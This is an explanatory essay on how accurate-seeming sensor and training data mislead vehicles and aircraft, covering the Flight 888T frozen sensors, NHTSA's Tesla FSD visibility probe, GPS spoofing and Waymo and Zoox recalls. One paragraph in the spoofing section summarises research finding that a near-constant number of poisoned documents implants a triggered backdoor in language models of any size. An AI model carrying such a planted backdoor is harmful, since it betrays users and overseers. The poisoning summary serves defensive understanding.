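Comparing the 100 sensors with each other would not reveal the shared error, because it cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. Engineers could use these comparisons to measure only the independent error, though they could measure it very precisely.

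Adding a different type of sensor helps much more than adding identical ones. Another 9,900 identical sensors would reduce the error from 0.303 to 0.300 metres, while one sensor with an independent error of 0.5 metres would reduce it to 0.26 metres if the filter weighted it correctly. A filter that understated its existing error as 0.05 metres would give the new sensor a weight of only 1%, and the estimate would barely improve. Covariance intersection, a more cautious method, is safe when the correlation between errors is unknown. For these 100 sensors it would report an error of 0.5 metres, which does not understate the true error but wastes some of the information.

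A single cause can also make several supposedly independent sensors or components fail outright together, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose each of three sensors fails on 1 flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors fail on about 3 flights in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail, that cause alone produces a joint failure on 1 flight in 10,000, about 33 times as often.

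### Two frozen sensors on Flight 888T

XL Airways Germany Flight 888T was a check flight for an Airbus A320 due to return to Air New Zealand at the end of its lease. It took off from Perpignan in France on 27 November 2008 with seven people on board. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the three angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the accident, the aircraft heats the external vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies.

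The water froze at about 32,000 feet. Sensors 1 and 2 stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency (quoted in Albright, 2016, *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*). Both angles were normal for cruising flight and they differed by only 0.4 degrees, so they would have passed both a range check and a comparison with each other. The aircraft's monitoring system gave the crew no warning. Sensor 3 still worked, but the flight computers were designed to reject a reading that differed too much from the other two. When the aircraft later slowed down and its true angle of attack rose, sensor 3's correct reading became the one that differed.

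About 40 minutes after the sensors froze, the crew decided to demonstrate the system that prevents an A320 from stalling, which means losing lift because the angle of attack is too high. Airbus specified 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew began it at about 4,000 feet. They had been improvising since an air traffic controller refused their planned manoeuvres. They reduced thrust and waited for the protections to activate. The protections should have kept the aircraft from slowing below 107 knots, but they did not, because the flight computers were still using the frozen sensors' reading of about 4 degrees.

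The speed display was wrong for the same reason. The aircraft calculates its limit speeds from its current speed and angle of attack. Because the angle reading was frozen, the calculated limits stayed at the same fraction of the current speed. They fell as the aircraft slowed, so the crew could never reach them.

One cross-check did work. The aircraft estimates its weight both from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel used. The second estimate does not depend on the vanes, so its disagreement with the first revealed the fault. A message reading "CHECK GW" (for gross weight) appeared on a cockpit display, but the crew did not notice it.

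A stall warning sounded at 99 knots, triggered by sensor 3 at close to the correct angle. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The aircraft then rolled so violently that its airspeed measurements diverged. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to a mode without automatic trim. The monitoring had missed two blocked sensors but reacted to the effects of a violent manoeuvre. Nobody adjusted the trim by hand. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning, and everyone on board died.

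The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration, while the blocked sensors prevented the protections from triggering. At 14,000 feet, the same fault would have left the crew much more height to recover. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011), two of the investigators, explain that laboratories could test whether a sensor was watertight without mounting it as it is on an aircraft, so a sensor could pass the test and still let in water in service. They did not think this contributed to the accident.

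A similar failure occurred on a Lufthansa A321 near Pamplona in 2014. Sensors 1 and 2 froze again, but this time their readings were too high, so the stall protection put the aircraft into an unnecessary descent. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that a flight computer rejected data from the working third sensor because they differed from the other two. The pilots could fly level only by holding the stick two-thirds of the way back. The fault message named sensor 3, so the crew first switched off the air data unit connected to it, which did not help. They then disabled the protection by switching off one of the units connected to a frozen sensor.

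Maintenance errors can also cause faults in several sensors at once. A Sukhoi Superjet crashed near Moscow in July 2024 on a flight after maintenance, killing its crew of three. Russian investigators blamed incorrect installation of parts of its speed and angle-of-attack protection systems. An engineer had reportedly mounted two of the four angle-of-attack sensors about five degrees out of position.

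Aviation regulators accept that the usual checks have this gap. EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* describes a project that the EU aviation regulator managed from 2022 to 2024, with Airbus and the Delft University of Technology, on faults that existing checks miss because several sensors are wrong but consistent. One possible remedy is a virtual sensor, which is software that estimates a quantity from other measurements, such as the expected angle of attack from weight, speed and acceleration. The project also required that any new monitor not cause additional faults.

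### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A working camera can still produce poor data when the sun shines into it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that leaves the driver responsible for the car, relies on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the system, so that the car could warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this software works.

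NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

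Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

The count of nine crashes may be too low. Although Tesla has one of the world's largest collections of driving video, it told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility.

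The latest official step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, with a response due by 12 August. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data for the detection software contained, and how often the software was right or wrong. It also asks which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla can answer that last question only with evidence from outside the detection software, such as crash reports, human labels or other sensors.

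The letter also asks Tesla to explain a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and to describe any changes that reduced false alarms. False alarms are a serious problem for such a detector. Suppose poor visibility impairs the cameras in 1 of every 1,000 minutes, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but gives an alert in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Drivers might soon ignore the alerts, but a less sensitive detector would miss more of the dangerous cases.

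One of the public statements that NHTSA asks Tesla to justify is a post saying that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". The mileage makes it likely that some Tesla has driven through almost every kind of weather, but it does not show that the company found those recordings and labelled them correctly, or that the cameras captured what fog was hiding. A check for out-of-distribution inputs might not help either, because glare at sunset is familiar and can still hide a car.

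Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that an engineering analysis typically comes before a recall, but it does not guarantee one. News reports up to early December 2026 mentioned neither a recall over this issue nor an end to the investigation.

### The dispute over cameras alone

People drive mainly by sight, so advocates of camera-only driving argue that images must contain enough information to drive well. Cameras are also cheap. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that a large robotaxi service would need millions of vehicles, and that Tesla's Cybercab would cost a fraction as much as a Waymo vehicle if the camera-only approach works. Cheaper cars could spread the technology's benefits sooner.

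Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. *Tesla All In for Computer Vision* quotes him as asking in April 2021, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered that vision is much more precise, so Tesla should concentrate on it. In August 2025 he went further and said that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention" (Electrek, 2025).

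A simple calculation shows when this could be true. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 0.2 metres in clear air and 5 metres in fog, while a radar has an error of 1 metre in both. The errors are independent, and the software takes a weighted average:

| Conditions | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Camera alone | 0.20 m |
| Clear | Both, with correct weights | 0.196 m |
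| Clear | Both, with equal weights | 0.51 m |
| Fog | Camera alone | 5.0 m |
| Fog | Both, with the correct weights for clear air | 4.8 m |
| Fog | Both, with the correct weights for fog | 0.98 m |

On a clear day, the radar barely reduces the error even if the software uses it well, and more than doubles it if the software doesn't. Musk's argument is therefore reasonable for a car that drives mostly in clear weather and has poor fusion software. In fog, the radar reduces the error by about 80%, but only if the software recognises that the camera has become unreliable, so a car with radar needs degradation detection too.

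But radar makes that detection much easier. In this example, the two distances would differ by more than 3.06 metres in only about one in 370 readings in clear air, but in more than half of readings in fog. The conflict that Musk describes as a risk is also a sign that something is wrong. The software does not have to decide immediately which sensor to trust, because the car can slow down until the sensors agree again. Without another type of sensor, the software has to recognise poor images from the images themselves or from other information, such as a weather report.

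Lidar has the further advantage of measuring that something is in the way before any software has to classify it, whereas a camera system has to infer this from an image. In CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars*, the self-driving car commentator Brad Templeton argues that lidar will never fail to detect a train or truck, even if the software cannot tell what it is. "Never" is too strong, since lidar loses range in dense fog.

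The evidence from Tesla's switch away from radar is suggestive but weak. Reports of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, increased significantly after Tesla disabled its radars, according to Washington Post research cited by CarAdvice. But the number of reports also depends on how many cars are on the road and how much publicity the problem gets. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar. Tesla has also given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to the limitations of relying on vision alone, though the document's contents would matter much more than its title.

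Musk also said that Waymo's vehicles could not drive on highways because of sensor contention. Futurism replied that they had been driving on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. California has since approved driverless Waymo service on freeways, so conflicts between sensors did not rule it out.

None of this proves that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. NHTSA is investigating the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, which better detection software might fix without new hardware. In 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. This may recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could do little about fog or dust so thick that no light from the car ahead reaches the camera.

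### Counterfeit signals and poisoned training data

The checks described so far test whether readings are plausible, but not where they came from. Spoofing means sending counterfeit signals to a sensor, for example to make a satellite receiver calculate a false position. The receiver may measure the signals and solve its equations correctly, but the signals are not authentic. If all the counterfeit signals are consistent, integrity monitoring detects no problem. Adding receivers of the same type would not help much if they all received the same counterfeit signals, which makes spoofing a deliberate common-cause failure.

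Europe's Galileo satellites add cryptographic authentication to some of their navigation messages, which lets a receiver verify that the content is genuine. An attacker could still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it after a delay, so it is useful to check the satellite position against wheel sensors, inertial sensors or a lidar map. To deceive the whole vehicle, an attacker would then have to falsify several kinds of measurement consistently.

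People can also falsify data long before a vehicle uses them by inserting harmful examples into a training set, which is called data poisoning. A larger training set does not necessarily protect against this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every scale to implant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The poisoned share of the data could therefore be much smaller for the larger models.

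Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. They tested language models, so their results do not show how many false sensor recordings would corrupt a driving model. Data that a driving company records itself may also be harder to poison than text collected from the public internet.

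## What is lost when the context of the data is missing?

Accurate data can mislead people who do not know what the data mean. In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a units mistake. Ground software calculated the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation team read the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the team underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. The spacecraft passed about 57 kilometres above Mars instead of the planned 226.

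Context can be missing because it was not passed along with the data, as happened with the orbiter, or because a system has it when making a decision but fails to use it. For example, a robotaxi may detect a row of traffic cones and still drive between them. Better records solve the first problem but can only help engineers diagnose the second.

### Accurate records that are easy to misread

| Missing fact | What the record shows | Likely mistake |
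|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Lidar points from the day after a repair | Applying the old mounting angle and putting the kerb in the wrong place |
| Software version | Two cars behave differently at one junction | Blaming chance, when only one car had the new software |
| Map version | A car stops on an empty road | Calling it phantom braking, when the map showed a stop line there |
| Weather | A car takes unusually long to stop | Suspecting the brakes, when the road was icy |
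| Task | A car circles a block four times | Reporting a routing fault, when the car was mapping the block |
| Who was in control | A smooth stop for a pedestrian | Crediting the software, when a test driver braked |
| Why someone kept the clip | Hundreds of near misses with cyclists | Treating near misses as common, when a trigger selected them |

Some of these facts are easy to recover later. An engineer who knows the time and place can look up the weather in a public archive. But if nobody logged that a test driver was braking, the video may not show it.

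### Labels that leave out pedestrians

Labels are also context, because they identify what an image contains for a training program. Brad Dwyer of Roboflow, a company that sells tools for managing image datasets, checked all 15,000 images in a driving dataset released by the online school Udacity. In *A Popular Self-Driving Car Dataset Is Missing Labels for Hundreds of Pedestrians* (2020), Dwyer reported problems in 4,986 of them, or 33%. Annotators had missed thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists. They had left 217 images unlabeled even though these contained road users or traffic lights.

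Udacity's dataset was a teaching resource, so its error rate may be a poor guide to commercial data. But *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang et al., 2022) reports that more than 70% of the validation scenes in a dataset from Lyft's self-driving division lacked a box around at least one object. The error rate per object would be far lower, since each scene contains many objects over many frames.

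Missing labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators missed 100 of them. A perfect detector finds all 1,000, but the scoring program counts the 100 unlabeled pedestrians as false alarms and reports a precision of 90%, while a detector that misses the same 100 people gets a perfect score.

More data can help if the labelling errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, and the trained network still classified over 90% of test images correctly. Random errors don't favour any one wrong label, so enough correct labels outweigh them. Annotators' mistakes are often less random. If they work from single frames, they may repeatedly miss people who are mostly hidden behind parked vans. A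 network trained on their labels will learn to treat such people as background, and adding more frames labelled in the same way would reinforce the mistake.

### Copying the driver without the reason

Imitation learning trains a model to do what a human driver did in each recorded situation. The recording contains the driver's actions but not the reasons for them, so the model may learn to respond to cues that accompanied the driver's action but did not cause it, an error called causal confusion.

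*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a brake lamp on the dashboard. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, and the camera takes ten frames a second. Each minute then has 600 frames, 20 of them with the brakes on. If the lamp responds one frame late, a model that brakes whenever the lamp is on is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 99.7% of frames. A model that looks for pedestrians and gets 1% of frames wrong would score only 99%. But when the first model drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the lamp stays off until the brake is pressed.

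The original experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games. De Haan and colleagues gave the models the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games appeared as a number on the screen. The models could still predict the expert's recorded actions well, but they performed much worse when they had to play. The researchers proposed training a network that could act on any subset of the inputs, then finding which subset worked by letting the network play or by asking the expert what to do when different subsets led to different actions. More recordings of the same kind would not have shown which input the expert was responding to, because the lamp and the pedestrian predict the same action in nearly all of them.

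In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo warned that a network might learn to stop at a stop sign only when its recent motion showed that it was already slowing down. To prevent this, they hid the past motion in half of the training examples. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes a related fault. A car that is stationary in one frame is nearly always stationary in the next, so the simulated cars learned to associate low speed with staying still and sometimes failed to start moving again.

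The same shortcut can produce good results in open-loop tests. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li and colleagues, 2024) examined nuScenes, a public dataset in which about 74% of the driving is straight ahead. A planner given only data on the car's own motion scored about as well as planners that used camera images.

Researchers disagree about the underlying problem. Spencer and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that it is distribution shift, which the model causes by acting on its own earlier decisions. On this view, engineers do not need to work out the causes of each action if they can test the model in a simulator or ask an expert to correct it, so here too the recordings alone are not enough.

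### What a takeover hides

When a test driver takes over from the software, the log records what the driver did next but not what the software would have done. Suppose a prototype meets 1,000 difficult junctions and would fail at 50 of them without intervention. Its test drivers take over at 200 junctions, including 48 of those 50. The software handles the other 800 and fails at two, so its failure rate appears to be 0.25% instead of the true 5%. If the log does not record who was in control, the drivers' 200 junctions are also counted as successes for the software, and the apparent rate falls to 0.2%.

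Missing context can have a large effect. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 contacts between Waymo's vehicles and other road users or objects over about 6.1 million miles, mostly with a test driver on board. Of these, 18 actually happened and 29 occurred in simulations of what would have followed if the driver had not taken over. The simulated count is less certain because it depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, but leaving it out would have hidden most of the contacts.

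Takeovers also affect training data. The seconds before a takeover may show the behaviour that engineers want to remove, and an imitation model will copy it unless somebody marks it as bad. But a driver may also take over because a shift has ended, which does not indicate a software fault. Engineers therefore need a log that records the reason for each takeover as well as its time.

### Closed freeways that looked open

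Recall reports filed with NHTSA are the best public evidence of robotaxis failing to use context. A failure can occur in detection (registering that something is there), interpretation (working out what it means) or planning (choosing how to respond). Waymo and Amazon's Zoox left the standard form's field for the cause of the defect blank in their reports on freeway construction, school buses and smoke. The evidence therefore comes from their descriptions of the defect, the events and the remedy.

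NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In Phoenix in April, vehicles failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them on six occasions. The software may have failed to detect the signs, or it may have detected them without connecting them to the ramp. Roadworks crews had planned the closures in advance, so the missing context existed before the vehicles set out.

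On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning error and the second an error of detection or interpretation, but it is unclear how much each contributed. A coned-off lane may be smooth, wide and empty, so software that ranks lanes by visible hazards could easily rank it above a lane with traffic.

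To fix the problem, Waymo improved its vehicles' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority, made the vehicles slow down when they might be in one, and changed its operations to identify planned closures better. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

The problem continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Another vehicle briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California had approved freeways as part of Waymo's operational design domain a year earlier, but it barred Waymo's vehicles from them, and Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions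 or injuries from these events but was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Eleven incidents after a software fix show that the fix was incomplete, but determining whether it reduced the incident rate would require knowing how many closed lanes the vehicles encountered before and after it.

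### School buses and the rule about getting out of the way

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes vehicles that stopped or began to stop for such a bus and then drove on too early. The vehicles had evidently detected the bus, but they also had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. If the software calculated that the car might be in the way, it could prioritize moving over staying stopped.

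The feature had caused no such trouble before Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions caused it to wrongly classify the car as obstructing a priority vehicle. The filing therefore suggests that the failure began with an error of interpretation, which a planning rule then acted on. It also shows that adding context can cause harm, since a rule about making room for buses is sensible on most streets but dangerous when children are crossing.

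Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. Since the rollout was still under way that day, a reader would need a log of each vehicle's software version to tell whether the car cited on 14 November already had the fix.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo vehicle that stopped for a school bus in clear daylight in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The vehicle sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software had identified the right question,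 but the assistant supplied the wrong context.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, and the January case shows that their cause may differ from the original one.

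Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, so the period after the fix could be several times as long. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 20 in the next eight, two-thirds would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. Outsiders cannot compare the actual rates because NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

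Waymo's answer that it has received no citations since March has a similar weakness, because citations depend on somebody catching the violation. The Austin bus had cameras to record cars that pass its stop arms, but passing a bus without them might not lead to a ticket. The first known event in Waymo's filing did not lead to a citation either, and Waymo found it only through its own monitoring.

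### Smoke, floodwater and a hidden police officer

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, where firefighters had not yet put out any cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed with help from a remote operator. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). This wording does not distinguish a failure of detection from a failure of interpretation or planning. The hard braking shows that the vehicle eventually reacted to something, but not whether it had registered the smoke earlier and treated it as harmless.

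Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but its fleet has 105 vehicles, so this is only modest evidence that such events are rare. The recall came about a week after the top US road safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

Waymo's flood recall is easier to diagnose. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes vehicles that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. Detection worked, so the fault lay in assessing the danger or choosing the response. In NHTSA's Tesla investigation, by contrast, the main concern is impaired camera views.

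A vehicle can also lose context during an encounter. Claims Journal reports that Waymo's second recall in November followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed a police officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and the last signal still applied. Software that relies too heavily on the current view would lose the instruction when it lost sight of the officer.

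### Records that keep the context

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the best-known proposal for documenting data, lists questions about why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses suit it. A buyer of a driving dataset could learn from the answers that annotators worked from single frames. But a datasheet describes the whole collection, so it cannot show who was driving in a given clip.

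Provenance records trace each item of data back to its source. For a clip, they would list the vehicle, calibration, software and map versions, the trigger that saved it, and everyone who later edited or labelled it. At 8 gigabits per second, a 20-second clip takes up 20 gigabytes, so a megabyte of context would add only 0.005% to the storage needed. Keeping the records correct as tools change and protecting information about places and people costs more than storing them.

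Tags for the operational design domain help engineers find gaps in their data, such as a lack of night driving in rain. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a common vocabulary for them. But tags are measurements and can be wrong. Detailed tagging also creates too many combinations to fill. Ten attributes with five values each give almost 10 million, most of which will contain no data. Broad tags avoid this problem but lose detail. For example, a "construction" tag would cover both a closed lane and the open lane beside it.

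Synchronised logs put events from different sources in the right order. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires cars to record when the system switches on or off and when it signals the driver to take over. Timing to within a second is usually enough to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but matching camera images with lidar points from a moving car requires millisecond precision, which calls for shared clocks and regular checks.

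Interface agreements specify what a supplier of data must provide and what the user may assume. For planned roadworks, an agreement between a road authority and a robotaxi company could cover how to identify a ramp, how quickly to report a change and what a missing report means. Without that last rule, "no closure reported" could mean either that the ramp is open or that nobody has updated the feed. Agreements also need enforcement. The specification for NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter required thruster data in newton-seconds, but the file supplied used pound-force seconds. Automatically comparing the file with an independent estimate of the spacecraft's motion might have exposed the error.

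### Context nobody thought to keep

A serious objection to all these remedies is that nobody can know in advance which context will matter. Gebru and colleagues concede that the creators of a dataset cannot anticipate every use of it. Before August 2025, Waymo's engineers had little reason to suspect that a new prediction method would make a courtesy to buses hazardous. In failure reports, too, a field that seemed unimportant may turn out to identify the type of failure. Trying to record everything would leave engineers with many fields that nobody checks.

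The objection is stronger against long lists of tags chosen by guesswork than against a policy of saving data that cannot be recovered later. With an accurate time and position, engineers can add weather, school hours or planned roadworks years afterwards, if somebody else kept those records. If the software version was also saved, they can rerun the old code on old sensor data and inspect calculations that nobody logged. The reason for a takeover or the picture on a remote assistant's screen may be lost within minutes, so it makes sense to save these first.

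Companies could also keep a small random sample of trips in full. If 3,000 vehicles each drove for ten hours a day and produced 3.6 terabytes an hour, keeping one hour in every 1,000 would require 108 terabytes a day. A large company could afford that, and the sample would preserve ordinary context that no trigger was designed to select. The sample would probably miss an event as rare as a robotaxi driving into a fire scene.

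## What happens when the world no longer matches the data?

Accurate, well-documented data can still mislead if conditions have changed since the recording. The right remedy depends on what changed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, distinguish several types of distribution shift. These are the main ones:

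| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The correct label for a given input | A detector trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Label shift | How common each label is | What each kind of object looks like | A rental company puts thousands of e-scooters on the streets |
| Concept shift | The correct label for a given input | The mix of inputs | A new law makes drivers give way to people waiting at a crossing, as well as to those already on it |

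If x is the input and y is its correct label, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x), label shift changes p(y) but not p(x|y), and concept shift changes p(y|x) but not p(x).

Label shift can change the best answer even if each class looks the same as before. Suppose half of all scooters and a tenth of all cyclists appear as the same blur at long range. If there is one scooter for every 20 cyclists, 20% of these blurs are scooters. If there are ten, 71% are scooters, so a model that still answers "cyclist" is usually wrong. Concept shift is worse for anyone with a large archive, because some of the old labels are now incorrect and training on more of them reinforces the old rule.

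### Fog in 1% of the log

Suppose a detector makes an error on 0.1% of clear frames and 5% of foggy ones, and 1% of the frames in a company's log are foggy. The error rate on the log is:

**0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%**

In a winter month, 20% of frames are foggy:

**0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%**

The error rate is seven times higher, although the detector is no worse than before in either kind of weather. A longer log with the same share of fog would not reveal the increase. With a million independent frames, the 95% margin of error around 0.149% is about 0.008 percentage points. With 100 million, it is about 0.0008 points, so the estimate looks more precise but is still wrong for winter.

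Engineers can estimate the winter error rate from the log if they split it by weather. A million frames include 10,000 foggy ones, enough to measure the 5% error rate in fog to within about 0.4 points. With a forecast of 20% fog, this gives a winter error rate of 1.08%, give or take 0.09 points. A longer log helps here because it contains more fog. But the calculation assumes that winter fog is no denser than the fog in the log, and the margin is too narrow if all the foggy frames came from a few mornings.

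If engineers can't predict how often the detector will face fog, they can require it to meet its error limit separately in clear air and in fog. It then meets the limit for any mixture of the two.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a general limit on how badly a model can perform after a shift. They call the setting that supplied the labelled data the source domain and the setting where the model will operate the target domain. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers:

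**target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ**

The divergence d measures how different the two domains are for the type of model in use. Two models of that type may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and ½d is the largest possible gap between the two disagreement rates. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single model, called the best joint model, can achieve in the two domains.

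The proof takes three steps:

1. In the target domain, a model can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Its target error is therefore at most the joint model's target error plus their disagreement rate there.
2. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than the rate in the source domain.
3. In the source domain, the two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

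Adding these up gives the bound, because the joint model's source and target errors together make λ.

More source data can reduce only the source error, and only to the lowest level that the type of model can achieve. It does not change d, the divergence between the domains, or λ, the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on both. Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. More images make this estimate more precise, but they do not make the domains more alike. Under the new crossing law, the same image needs a different answer before and after the change, so no single model does well on both domains and λ is large. Recording in new kinds of places can reduce d, but only because it changes the source domain.

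The actual error may be far below this upper bound. In the fog example, the share of foggy frames rises by 19 percentage points. If two models of the relevant type agree on every clear frame and disagree on every foggy one, ½d is 19 points and the bound is at least 19.1%, but the actual error is 1.08%. When the weather shifts from winter back to the log's average, the bound is over 20% even though the error falls to 0.149%. The bound is more useful for showing what has to be small for a model to transfer well than for predicting the model's error.

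Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to use a small amount of labelled target data. They trained models to minimise a weighted combination of source and target errors, and showed how the best weight depends on the divergence and the two sample sizes. In sentiment classification tests, intermediate weights did better than using only source data, using only target data or weighting every example equally. An autonomous-driving company could likewise give a few thousand labelled winter frames far more weight than their share of the data.

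### Shifts that a driving model causes itself

Fog can make camera images differ from the training data, but a model that imitates human drivers can also cause such a shift through its own mistakes. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few views from its edge. If the model drifts 30 centimetres to one side, the camera image differs slightly from those in the training data. This makes another mistake more likely, which may take the car even further from the situations in that data.

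*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the worst case for a model that imitates an expert. If the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step along the expert's route, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε, because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong on the expert's route. Over a one-minute drive of 600 steps, it would make 0.06 mistakes on average if they had no effect on later steps, but about 18 if it never recovered from its first mistake. Without recovery, the average for a two-minute drive would be about 69, nearly four times as many.

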